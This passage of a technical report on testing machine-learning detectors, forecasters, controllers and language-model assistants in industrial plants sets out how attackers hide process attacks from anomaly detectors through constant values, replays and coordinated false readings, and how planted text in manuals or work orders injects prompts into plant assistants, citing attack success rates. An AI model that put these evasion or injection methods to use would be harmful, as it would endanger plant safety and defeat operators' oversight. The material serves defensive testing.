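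The rule-based detector failed because most of its rules apply when something changes. With every value constant, the plant appeared to have stopped, and there was nothing for the rules to check. (The researchers had to rebuild this detector and could not reproduce its original scores on SWaT or WADI, so the published version may behave differently.)

The SVM resisted constants and noise because it compares several sensors with one another and over time. When the researchers retrained it without the comparison over time, constant values cut its recall from 0.99 to 0. When they trained it on one sensor, all three forgeries succeeded. *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022), a later study by the same two researchers, covered six detectors and found them generally susceptible. For each detector, at least one crude forgery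 worked better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks. The utility should therefore try constants and replays before more elaborate attacks.

Even a realistic forgery may work differently on a real network. Erba, Murillo and colleagues ran 25 concealment attacks in an emulated water network with working industrial traffic, and most reduced recall much less than the 2020 experiments had. Learning-based concealment cut recall from 0.86 to 0.81 for one attack on a tank and from 0.25 to 0.11 for another. Some replays made the attack easier to detect. In several cases, replaying whole network packets caused errors that left old values in place, and in one case recall fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The attacker had not planned these errors, and they would not have appeared in a test on recorded data.

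### 4. Count hidden attacks and false alarms separately

A single score can conceal whether forged readings hid an attack or caused false alarms, as the *FEVA-ICS* results show.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ten detectors on SWaT and four on BATADAL. Their attacker can alter sensor readings but not the on/off states of pumps and valves. The main attack, CorrShift, takes a block of readings (one minute of data on SWaT). It shifts one sensor by a constant amount, shifts the others up or down according to their correlation with the first, and runs the detector on the altered block. It repeats this with each sensor as the starting point and keeps the version that causes the most errors.

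The shift is 1% of each sensor's operating range, according to the appendix. As printed, the procedure adds the shift twice to the starting sensor, so that sensor may move by 2%. For the utility's level sensor, 1% would be 4 centimetres. The change is perfectly smooth within a block but can reverse direction between blocks, although the smoothness limit is supposed to prevent such reversals.

CorrShift also uses the true labels. It is designed to hide attack records and make the detector flag normal ones. An accuracy of zero therefore means the detector missed every attack record and raised a false alarm on every normal one. The table shows missed attacks and false alarms separately. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

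| Detector | Accuracy, before → after | Recall, before → after | Normal records flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.997 → 0 | 0.99 → 0 | 0.2% → 100% |
| SVM | 0.960 → 0.121 | 0.85 → 1 | 2.6% → 100% |
| Neural network with smoothing filter | 0.978 → 0.674 | 0.85 → 0.98 | 0.5% → 37% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.844 → 0.502 | 0.85 → 0 | 16% → 43% |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | 0.844 → 0 | 0.85 → 0 | 16% → 100% |
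| Decision tree (BATADAL) | 0.683 → 0.002 | 0.51 → 0 | 30% → 99.7% |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained (BATADAL) | 0.671 → 0.263 | 0.59 → 0.37 | 32% → 75% |

Ten of the 14 detectors missed all or nearly all of the attack records. The paper names the SVM as one of two that kept some robustness, but the SVM flagged every record. Its recall after the attack is 1, and its accuracy and precision are both 0.1214, which is the share of attack records in the data. This is weak evidence that it detected the tampering, because a worn sensor can also be wrong by 1%, and an operator would soon switch off a detector that never stopped alerting.

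CorrShift could not hide attacks from the network with the smoothing filter, and recall rose. But precision fell from 0.96 to 0.27, and the network flagged 37% of normal readings, which at one reading a second would be about 32,000 false alarms a day. This detector is fairly resistant to concealment but very vulnerable to attacks that cause alarm fatigue, a difference that its accuracy of 0.67 doesn't show.

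**Is the attacker's access realistic?** For every sensor it can alter, CorrShift needs the detector's verdict on a trial version of the data, or about two dozen verdicts for each minute of SWaT data. On a live detector, failed trials could raise alerts. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead watch passively for alerts, but that would reveal verdicts only on the real readings, not the trial ones. CorrShift also tries each shift on a whole one-minute block before choosing it, so a live attacker would have to hold back a minute of readings or predict them.

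This is a fair test against an attacker who has a private copy of the detector, perhaps from stealing the trained model or from buying the same product and training it on stolen recordings. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than the label "black-box" suggests.

*FEVA-ICS* also includes attacks through a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains to imitate the detector. These attacks were usually weaker. One cut a random forest detector's recall from 0.98 to 0.71, while CorrShift cut it to 0. The comparison is not quite even, because the surrogate attacks could change each scaled attack reading by only 0.001. But when the researchers raised that limit to 0.1 for the random forest, recall was still 0.76.

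The utility can query its own detector as often as it likes. It should count how many hidden attacks pass the 20- and 100-minute limits without an alert. To test for false alarms, it should alter recordings of quiet nights and count the alerts that would reach the operator. Anyone who can forge readings can cause some alert, for example by reporting 9 metres of water in a 4-metre tank, but an operator would recognise that as false, so it is more useful to find the smallest plausible change that causes an alert.

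### 5. Repeat the test after each defence

The utility must generate new forgeries whenever it changes a detector, because a defence that stops the old ones may fail against an attacker who adapts. A full run in *FEVA-ICS* took between 34 seconds and two and a half days, so repeating it is practical. The utility must also repeat the false-alarm test, since several defences reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

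**Adversarial training** adds manipulated records with correct labels to the training data. The evidence for it is mixed. In *FEVA-ICS*, it raised the decision tree's accuracy under attack from 0.002 to 0.263, but about 95% of the resulting alerts were false. The published scores also imply that the clean and manipulated tests of this model contained different shares of attack records, so its before and after figures may not be comparable. The naive Bayes model's accuracy under attack fell from 0.502 to 0. Neither version of that model caught any attack records, so the drop came entirely from additional false alarms. The two versions' scores on clean data are identical to four decimal places, which raises doubt about how much the extra training changed the model.

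Other studies are more favourable. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, proposed adversarial training to make supervised detectors more robust. Erba, Murillo and colleagues point out that the 2020 study's training and test data contained the same physical attacks. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report 95% accuracy on real SWaT attack data kept out of training. If the test data had SWaT's usual mix of normal and attack readings, that result is less impressive, because a detector that never raised an alert would score about 88%. *A False Sense of Security* (2022) found that machine-learning detectors for industrial systems do not generalise well to unknown attacks. An owner who tries adversarial training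 should therefore keep whole types of attack out of the training data and test on those.

The utility's autoencoder learns only from normal records, and Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't apply to such detectors. These detectors may not need it, since Erba and Tippenhauer trained a version of their resistant SVM on normal data alone and it withstood the crude forgeries just as well. Its resistance seems to have depended more on what it compared than on whether its training data included attacks.

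Smoothing may explain why one network in *FEVA-ICS* still caught attacks, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test the same network without its filter. Their filter combines 101 consecutive readings, which delays a change by about 50 readings. That is about 50 seconds on SWaT, but it would be about 50 minutes at the utility, far beyond the 20-minute limit. A shorter filter would reduce the delay, but a false reading that stays constant for longer than the filter's span would pass through it.

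**Using detectors with different time windows** is a reasonable idea with little evidence behind it. Ghosh and colleagues tested forgeries made for one detector on another, in four pairings. In three of these, CorrShift's forgeries fooled the second detector on 74% to 96% of records. In the fourth, where the first detector read windows of four records and the second read single records, the rate was only 12.14%. They conclude that a difference in time windows limits transfer. But 12.14% is also the share of attack records in SWaT, so the second detector may have missed every attack while classifying the normal records correctly. A utility that pairs two detectors should measure how many attacks get past both.

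Physical rules are good at catching forgeries that leave the underlying problem visible. A 1% shift in a reading may fool a neural network, but it is too small to hide an emptying tank. After an hour with the inlet shut, the utility's tank is at 1.50 metres, and a shift of 4 centimetres would still leave the reported level far below 2.40 metres. An ordinary low-level alarm would catch this as long as its own reading was not completely false.

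Constant values are harder to detect. Suppose an attacker keeps reporting a level of 2.40 metres, a pressure of 23.5 kilopascals, and an inflow and outflow of 4.5 cubic metres a minute. These readings satisfy both of the utility's rules indefinitely, and the autoencoder would probably accept them too. The utility can easily add a rule that alerts when readings stop varying, but an attacker could evade it by replaying old data. *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2023) presents an attack for someone who knows the detector's rules. It works against detectors that are not neural networks too, and it completely evaded a wide range of them.

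A reading that the attacker cannot alter helps a detector more than any improvement to the model. When Erba and Tippenhauer replayed all three of the SVM's sensors, its recall fell from 1.00 to 0. When one of the three stayed genuine, recall was 0.77. This was a simulation with very few sensors, but wherever one reading stays genuine, the attacker has to match the false readings to a value they don't control.

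Authentication can help protect sensor readings. If sensors sign their messages, an attacker on the network can't forge them unnoticed, but one who controls the detector's computer still can. Signing also doesn't help if an attacker has tampered with the sensor itself. Installation is often the weak point. *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) examines products that use OPC UA, a modern industrial protocol with built-in security, and finds that many deployments either lack its full guarantees or depend on no attacker being present when someone sets up a new device. The utility should ask the supplier to demonstrate what happens when an unknown device tries to connect.

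The other way is to add a separate instrument. Suppose the utility's tests show that an attacker on the SCADA link can hide a shut inlet every time by replaying all four signals. No new threshold will fix that, because the detector receives genuine records of normal operation. The utility could fit two more float switches, wired to their own alarm like the existing one. With the inlet shut, a switch at 1.20 metres would trigger after 80 minutes, within the 100-minute limit, and with the inlet fully open, a switch at 2.70 metres would trigger after 15 minutes, within the 20-minute limit. The detector could still help find faults and careless attacks, but the utility should not rely on it to catch this replay attack.

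## Testing models that forecast or control the process

Testers can count a detector's errors because each verdict is right or wrong. A forecast or a control command is nearly always slightly wrong, and whether the error matters depends on its direction, its timing and how much margin the plant has left. An average forecast error gives equal weight to a forecast that is 5% too high and one that is 5% too low, but their consequences can differ. If the fictional water utility plans its pumping from a forecast of tomorrow's demand, the high forecast makes it pump some water earlier than it needed to, while the low one may let the tank run dry on a hot evening.

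Testers therefore have to measure the error's effects on the process, such as lost reserve, spilled water, tripped lines or wasted money. One way is to simulate the same period with and without the disturbance and compare the results. *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) does this for pump outages, and includes the recovery afterwards. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes measures for AI that recommends ways to relieve overloaded power lines. These include the number of time steps before the grid fails, how far performance falls and for how long, and how often false inputs change the AI's recommendation. The last of these is a poor guide to harm, because a single changed recommendation may cause a blackout while a hundred others may do little harm.

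### Load forecasts and missing reserve

Grid operators use a forecast of electricity demand, or load, to decide which generators to run the next day. They also schedule spare capacity, called reserve, in case the forecast is too low. Temperature strongly affects demand, and operators mostly get temperature forecasts from outside weather services. An attacker may be able to alter these temperature forecasts without entering the operator's network.

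Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks on load forecasting using Swiss load data and a simulated system of seven generators. Their attacker did not know the forecasting model's parameters. In one version, the attacker trained a substitute model on the same data as the real model, an assumption that favours the attacker. In the other, the attacker submitted trial inputs to the real model and observed its forecasts. Changing the input temperatures by at most 4°F (2.2°C) raised the average forecast error from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%.

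The simulated operator kept a reserve of 3% of the forecast. The table applies that rule to a system whose true load is 1,000 MW.

| Forecast | Capacity scheduled, with reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 984 MW (1.6% too low) | 1,014 MW | 14 MW to spare |
| 900 MW (10% too low) | 927 MW | 73 MW short |
| 1,100 MW (10% too high) | 1,133 MW | 133 MW more than needed |

The reserve runs out once the forecast is 2.9% too low. Real generators come in large units, so an operator may happen to have more capacity running than this.

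In ten weeks of simulated operation with forecasts lowered by an attacker, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27% or 31% of days, depending on the attack. On at least 85% of days, the scheduled generators could not change their output fast enough to follow the load. Chen and colleagues don't report these rates for unaltered forecasts, so ordinary forecast errors may account for some of the failures. Attacks that raised the forecasts mainly increased costs, because the operator started generators it didn't need. On the worst days, the extra cost equalled that of four or five hours of normal operation.

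Margins are much thinner after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated this process on a standard test network with 123 buses (connection points), split into four microgrids (sections that can run on their own generation). The attacker could query the forecasting model and alter its weather inputs.

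| Microgrid | Fewest altered weather values that caused a failure | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

In the first stage of restoring microgrid 4, the load differed from the falsified forecast by 21 kW, and the generators made up the difference. In the second stage, the load was 2,844 kW, about 22 kW (0.8%) above the forecast, and the restoration failed. By then, the simulation limited how quickly the balancing generators could change their output. A test that measured only forecast error would have given the two stages similar scores.

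Chao and colleagues combine ease and damage in one index, the share of load left without power divided by the number of altered values. In Microgrid 4, altering four values left 81% of the load without power, which gives an index of about 0.20. A cruder attack that altered 72 values cut power to 86% of the same microgrid's load, but its index is only 0.012. An owner should report the share of load lost and the number of altered values separately, because an attacker who can alter four values in a weather feed can probably alter 72.

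The harm can also be purely financial. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked a price forecaster trained on German market data, with full knowledge of the model. They then simulated the production schedules of factories that use such forecasts to shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. When the changes to the data were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the savings from flexible production. The error's effect on the order of hours by price mattered more than its size. If a forecast is €20 too high in every hour, the cheapest hours are still the cheapest and the schedule barely changes, but a smaller error that swaps a cheap hour with an expensive one makes the factory buy at the wrong time.

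### Why coordinated false readings pass the residual test

State estimation combines meter readings into a consistent picture of a grid's voltages and power flows. Operators use it to set generator output and prepare for equipment failures. The estimator is usually a conventional calculation, but researchers increasingly add learned detectors to protect it.

The conventional protection is the residual test. Suppose 100 MW flows into a substation and two lines carry 60 MW and 40 MW out. Three meters measure these flows, each with a typical error of 1 MW. The estimator finds the flows that best fit all three readings, then computes:

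J = Σ (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ(x̂)*)² / *σᵢ*²

Here *zᵢ* is a reading, *x̂* is the estimated state of the grid, *hᵢ(x̂)* is the reading that this state should produce, and *σᵢ* is the meter's typical error. With three readings and two unknown flows, ordinary measurement errors push J above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 can be the alert threshold.

If an attacker changes the second line's reading from 40 to 50, the measured outflows exceed the inflow by 10 MW. J rises to about 33, and the test raises an alert. If the attacker also changes the first line's reading from 60 to 50, the measured outflows equal the inflow again and J returns to zero. The operator now sees two equally loaded lines, although the first carries 10 MW more than its reading shows and might be close to its limit.

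The same reasoning applies to a whole grid. In a linear approximation, the readings are *z* = *Hx* plus noise, where the matrix *H* describes how the state determines the readings. An attacker who adds *Hc* to the readings shifts the estimate by *c*, but the residuals do not change:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The test can detect only that readings disagree with each other. For this perfect version of the attack, the attacker must know *H* and control every meter the change affects.

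In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with neither advantage on a simulated 300-bus grid, using a year of demand data from the US grid operator PJM. The grid had sensors at 87 buses, and the attacker controlled 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of them. The attacker learned approximate relationships between power and voltage from those sensors' past readings. On average, 83% of the attacks passed the residual test and 84% evaded ten learned detectors, which the researchers set to raise false alarms about 5% of the time. For comparison, a detector that flagged 5% of hours at random would miss 95% of attacks.

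Learned detectors catch some attacks that the residual test misses, because they also look for unusual patterns over time. When the attacker controlled every sensor, one older method passed the residual test 96% of the time but evaded the learned detectors only 12% of the time. Adding physical consistency checks to a graph neural network detector, which takes account of how the buses connect, cut another method's evasion rate from 90% to 12%. The new attack still evaded the best physics-informed detector 74% of the time, even though the detectors had been trained on examples of it.

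The measured harm was that demand appeared at the wrong buses. The absolute errors at all buses added up to 4.11 GW, or 22% of total load. Each misplaced megawatt counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it wrongly appears, so roughly 2 GW was misplaced. Total demand was wrong by only about 30 MW on average, so a check on the total would probably miss the attack. Islam and colleagues did not simulate how operators would respond, and their results do not show whether any line would have tripped.

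Defenders can also change the grid that the attacker has learned. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a system that uses a pool of detectors and varies the electrical reactance of some lines. In simulation, its accuracy in detecting attacks designed to fool learned detectors was up to 94.2%. It requires line equipment that can make these adjustments, and an attacker who keeps recording may be able to learn the new settings. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for readings with too little random noise, because machine-generated readings may contain less of it than real ones.

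### How errors build up in a learned controller

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent learns to control a process by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a score, or reward, for the results. It chooses each action based on its readings of the process, so a false reading can make a harmful action look like the best one.

Suppose the utility replaces its tank's control logic with an agent that has learned to match inflow to demand and add an extra 1.5 cubic metres a minute for every 5 centimetres the level is below 2.40 metres. If the sensor always reads 5 centimetres low, the agent stops adding extra water when the true level reaches 2.45 metres, because the reported level is then 2.40. But if an attacker holds the reported level at 2.35 metres, the agent keeps adding the extra 1.5 cubic metres a minute. The true level rises by half a centimetre a minute, and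 the tank overflows after 5 hours and 20 minutes. No single command is unusual, but the added water accumulates. Mustafa and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a level reading that is too high keeps a pump running until the tank is empty and the pump may burn out.

Errors also build up because an agent's mistakes can take the process into states the agent rarely met in training, where its next action may be worse. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this compounding distinguishes attacks on agents from attacks on ordinary prediction. A test therefore has to run long enough for the process to reach a limit. In the tank example, a one-hour test would end with the level at 2.70 metres and no harm done.

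In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked an agent that controls voltage on a simulated 123-bus network with many solar panels. The attacker had full knowledge of the agent and could change voltage readings by up to 10% of the normal voltage, enough to move a reading from one edge of the permitted range (5% either side of normal) to the other. With true readings, the agent let voltages leave this range 650 times over 50 simulated days. An attack that computed each change in one step raised the count to 3,000, and one that refined its changes over several steps raised it to 5,437.

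The ranking by reward was the opposite, because the reward also covers power losses and equipment switching. It fell from −7.11 to −23.34 under the simple attack but only to −19.96 under the refined one, so a tester who used the reward alone would have prepared for the less dangerous attack.

Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) left white-box attacks out of their survey of attack methods in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* because they consider such attacks less realistic in working plants. Chung and Zhang's figures are therefore best read as a worst case.

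### Defences against false inputs

An operator can compare temperatures from two weather services and investigate when they disagree. But two services often differ by 1°F even when neither has been attacked, so this check could miss a harmful change. In the Swiss tests, a 1°F change moved the load forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, when the load was between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. On a 1,000 MW system, the equivalent would be 50 to 80 MW, more than the whole reserve. The services may also share a source. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that corrupted observations can change the extreme-weather forecasts of AI weather models, so two services that use the same observations could both be wrong. An attacker could also compromise the forecasting provider, and *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a cyberattack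 on one in 2018.

**Limits on outputs.** The operator can reject a forecast outside the plausible range for the season and day of the week. A range wide enough for a heatwave may still admit a forecast that is 10% too low, so a simple second forecast based on temperature and the calendar is a tighter check. When the two forecasts differ by more than the reserve, the operator can schedule for the higher one until someone finds the cause. A physical model can block any controller command that would take the process past a limit, but only if the model starts from the true state. If an attacker has forged a level reading of 2.35 metres, adding a little more water looks safe. The utility's rule comparing level change with flow would expose the forgery, unless the attacker also forged the flows.

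Chao and colleagues suggest giving fixed-output generators more of the load early in a restoration, so that flexible generators have room to respond later. This margin also helps with forecast errors that aren't caused by an attack, but it may limit how much load the operator can restore later.

**Robust training.** Chung and Zhang also trained agents on falsified readings. An agent trained against the refined attack had no voltage violations under either attack. An agent trained only against the simple attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the refined one. The better result covers only 50 simulated days and the size of change used in training. If the days were independent, zero failures in 50 would still be compatible with failures on up to about one day in 17. The ordinary agent also controlled the system less well with true readings, so some of the improvement may have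 come from generally better training.

The benefit can be much smaller in forecasting. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) reduced the error under attack by at most 10%. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which robust training made forecasts less accurate on data that had not been tampered with.

Redesigning a controller can also reduce an attack's effect on one part of a process while increasing it on another. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) restructures the controller of a simulated four-tank process without changing how it performs normally. Under a false reading, two tanks stayed closer to their intended levels than with the original controller, but the other two strayed further. Testers should therefore record the harm to every part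 of the process that has a limit.

All the harm figures in these three cases come from simulations, some of which used real demand or price data. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, argues that attacks on grid models need testing in realistic conditions, because false data must obey physics and communication protocols. A testbed could show that some of these attacks are impractical, or that real equipment reacts worse than the simulated version.

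### What a certificate covers

Tests try a finite number of attacks. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about every input within a stated distance of the true one. For a load forecast, it might state:

if |*δᵢ*| ≤ 2°F for every temperature *i*, then |*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ 25 MW

Here *x* is the set of true inputs, *δ* is the attacker's change and *f* is the forecasting model. An operator could use the certificate by adding 25 MW of reserve to the amount that covers ordinary errors. No attack within the 2°F limit could then use up the ordinary reserve. But the certificate does not show that *f*(*x*) is a good forecast, and it does not apply if the attacker changes a temperature by 3°F or also falsifies the load history.

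The size limit in certificates for small changes is a particular weakness. Anand and Pappas argue that real attackers have to avoid detection but don't have to keep their changes below a fixed size. Their bounds on the forecast error for one kind of model show that instability and a larger internal state can make it more vulnerable. They also describe attacks that slowly build up a large error inside an unstable model while causing almost no change in the detector's readings. A certificate for small changes would not cover such attacks, because it assumes that every change stays within the limit.

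For a controller, the owner also needs a proof about the process. A certificate for the tank agent might show that a reading error of up to 5 centimetres changes the inflow by at most 1.5 cubic metres a minute. That bound still allows an extra 1.5 cubic metres every minute, enough to overflow the tank. To prove that the level stops at 2.45 metres, an engineer must combine the bound with a model of the tank, the valve and customers' demand. The proof holds only while that model is accurate, so a stuck valve would invalidate it. The attacker who holds the reading at 2.35 metres would also invalidate it, because the reading error passes 5 centimetres as soon as the water starts to rise.

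## Connecting language models and agents to plant data

Language models process text, unlike the detectors, forecasters and controllers discussed so far, which process numbers. People write much of the text in a plant, including shift logs, work orders, manuals and alarm descriptions, so an attacker who cannot forge a sensor reading may still be able to add a sentence to one of these.

A language-model assistant answers questions or drafts documents and code for a person to use. An agent also calls other software, such as a database or a work-order system, and uses the result to choose its next step.

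### What is on sale and what is experimental

The clearest commercial products are for drafting controller code. One example is Siemens' Engineering Copilot TIA, an assistant for TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens PLCs. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a company presentation, lists the assistant's functions, which include writing, testing and documenting code and giving guidance on the portal. In November 2025, Siemens was still testing the assistant's autonomous functions with pilot customers.

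Siemens' newer Eigen Engineering Agent carries out such tasks instead of only suggesting how to do them. It can write PLC code and create operator screens, according to Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026). ManufacturingTomorrow's *Siemens launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* reported in April 2026 that the agent was generally available after pilots with over 100 customers in 19 countries. By June, Siemens was saying that more than 100 companies in 19 countries were using it. Because the two counts are so similar, the June figure may consist largely of pilot customers, and it doesn't show how many run the agent's code in a working plant. All About Industries reported that thyssenkrupp planned to equip its sites worldwide with a Siemens assistant from 2025, but this isn't evidence that the sites are using it.

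Language models can also summarise alarms and search manuals. At least one product for plants deals with security alerts. SecurityInfoWatch's *Dragos Launches EmberAI to Bring OT-Native AI to Industrial Cybersecurity* (2026) describes EmberAI, which helps industrial security teams decide which threats to handle first.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a public test for agents that query plant data. It has more than 140 questions about tasks such as condition monitoring and maintenance scheduling, which agents answer in a simulated environment. Developers have submitted over 500 agents, which suggests high interest but is little evidence of deployment. Agents that act on equipment are mostly at the research stage. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes agents that call machine functions through OPC UA. *IndustriConnect* (2026)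 presents a prototype that links AI assistants to several plant protocols, and it explicitly offers no evidence from production use.

### How an attacker's text reaches the model

Suppose an operator asks an assistant why a pump is vibrating. The software finds recent work orders and the relevant pages of the manual and adds them to the prompt along with the question and the developer's instructions. Anyone who writes part of a work order or the manual can attempt an indirect prompt injection by including an instruction in it.

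An attacker can use a supplier's manual to get a prompt injection into the assistant without reaching the plant network, and the injected text may be invisible to a human reader. Injections could also arrive in contractors' maintenance notes, in support tickets, which outsiders may be able to open, or in alarm text, which often includes a device name or description that someone typed in. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests a close parallel in computer network operations, where agents read tickets, logs and runbooks.

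David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to fix. A developer can send a database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Marking which parts of a prompt are data makes attacks harder, but a filter that blocks known phrases fails because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

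Plant records make filtering even harder because they are full of legitimate instructions. For example, the assistant has to pass on a manual's instruction that the technician shut a valve before opening a housing.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured several defences on general-purpose agents:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Content filter | 41.0% |
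| Filter and stricter prompt structure | 23.4% |
| Complete set of defences | 8.7% |

Even the lowest rate is high for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If ten planted notes each had an independent 8.7% chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 60%.

Another approach is to prevent retrieved text from influencing which actions the agent takes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers, warns that this isolation may severely reduce an agent's usefulness in complex tasks. The loss would be small for many plant uses. For example, an assistant that looks up manual pages doesn't need the text of those pages to decide which software to call next.

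### Attacks on industrial documents

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested prompt injection on six industrial document tasks, including turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. They ran 3,000 attacks on five models using synthetic documents, and 65.1% succeeded. Text hidden in a source document worked 57.0% of the time, and text added to the end of the prompt worked 73.2% of the time. A supplier or contractor could normally insert text only in the source document.

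The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (the paper gives the version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another), 55.8% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and between 84% and 90% against three small open models. The models other than Claude date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. Still, the high rates for small open models matter to any plant that runs its own model.

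For work orders, attacks that falsified information succeeded 97% of the time, while those that tried to make the model omit something succeeded 27% of the time. The 97% is an average over all five models, so if each had the same number of trials, the attacks must have succeeded against Claude more than 80% of the time on this task, even if they always succeeded against the other four. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works so well because a request to correct a value looks normal.

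The researchers counted successful attacks by searching each output for signs of the planted text, which may overstate some success rates. In one test, Claude ignored a false price but mentioned it in a warning, which a simple search could count as a success. In another, Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but repeated it in its warning, which did leak it. The researchers did not check whether the models' work was accurate without an attack.

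### A false note about a gauge

Suppose the fictional water utility gives its operators an assistant that reads maintenance notes, manuals and a daily export of tank readings but can't change anything in the plant. The level sensor has started to read 10 centimetres low, so the PLC holds the water at 2.50 metres while the screen shows 2.40. The extra 10 centimetres is harmless in a 4-metre tank, and the weekly comparison with the hand-read gauge should reveal the sensor error.

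Someone using a contractor's login adds a note that the gauge's scale has slipped and reads 10 centimetres too high. On Monday, an operator reads 2.50 on the gauge and 2.40 on the screen, and asks the assistant about the difference. The assistant finds the note and says the gauge has a known fault. The operator records the difference as explained and leaves the sensor in service. If the sensor's error later grows, the utility has lost one of its best checks on its retraining data.

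The note contains no instruction, so an injection filter would find nothing, and a model that ignored every planted instruction could still give the same answer. The utility could have broken the chain in four places:

- **When the contractor's note arrived.** The work-order system could hold any note that declares an instrument faulty until a second person confirms it.
- **In the assistant's answer.** An operator is more likely to question "an unconfirmed note from a contractor's account, dated Friday" than "a known fault".
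- **In the other readings.** Water 2.50 metres deep exerts 24.5 kilopascals, while 2.40 metres would exert 23.5. The pressure reading therefore supports the gauge, and the utility's rule comparing level with pressure should have raised an alert.
- **In the operator's procedure.** A written rule could require a sensor check whenever the gauge and the screen differ by more than 5 centimetres, whatever the assistant advises.

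The pressure rule and the written procedure work even if the model is completely misled, so the utility should put them in place before it tries to improve the assistant.

### Controller code written by AI

AI-written code can be dangerous even without an attacker. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written PLC programs on simulated equipment, using 100 tasks under varied operating conditions, for a total of 473 cases. Easy tasks involve one function, medium tasks coordinate several functions of one job, and hard tasks coordinate separate jobs that share equipment. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which wrote each program in a single attempt without tools or feedback. The violation rates cover only programs that ran.

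| Difficulty | Motion control: completed | Motion control: safety violation | Material handling: completed | Material handling: safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

A program can complete its task and still break a safety constraint. Kim and colleagues describe a typical failure in which a program commands a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper is slower than expected, but still within its specified range, the lift rises without the workpiece. An engineer reading the code could easily miss the error because the commands are in the right order.

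Basic checks don't catch such errors reliably. Even after GPT-5.5's program had passed a check of its format, inputs and outputs, 37% of cases ended in failure or a safety violation. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested eight models on 301 tasks by running their programs through successive control cycles. The pass rate was 87% for tasks whose reference solution had at most 20 lines, but 49% for those with more than 80. For these longer tasks, the share of programs that compiled was 24 percentage points higher than the share that worked.

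The evidence on more thorough automatic checking is mixed. In *SemaPLC* (2026), checking the specification, compiling the code and running it raised the share of correct behaviour from 23.1% to 54.1% on 65 tasks, but the model had to process nearly four times as much text. Kim and colleagues adapted SemaPLC and three similar systems to their own benchmark and found no consistent improvement over the same model working alone. The adapted SemaPLC completed 10% of hard material-handling cases, compared with 29% for the model alone. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the adapted systems had limited budgets, so neither result settles how much such checks help.

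Agents4PLC, another of the adapted systems, shows how checking can fail. It wrote a program to hand over a workpiece and the properties used to check that program. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, which could never happen. The program passed the checks because they contained the same error, but it could not do the job. Whoever writes the tests should work from the plant's requirements rather than the AI's interpretation of them.

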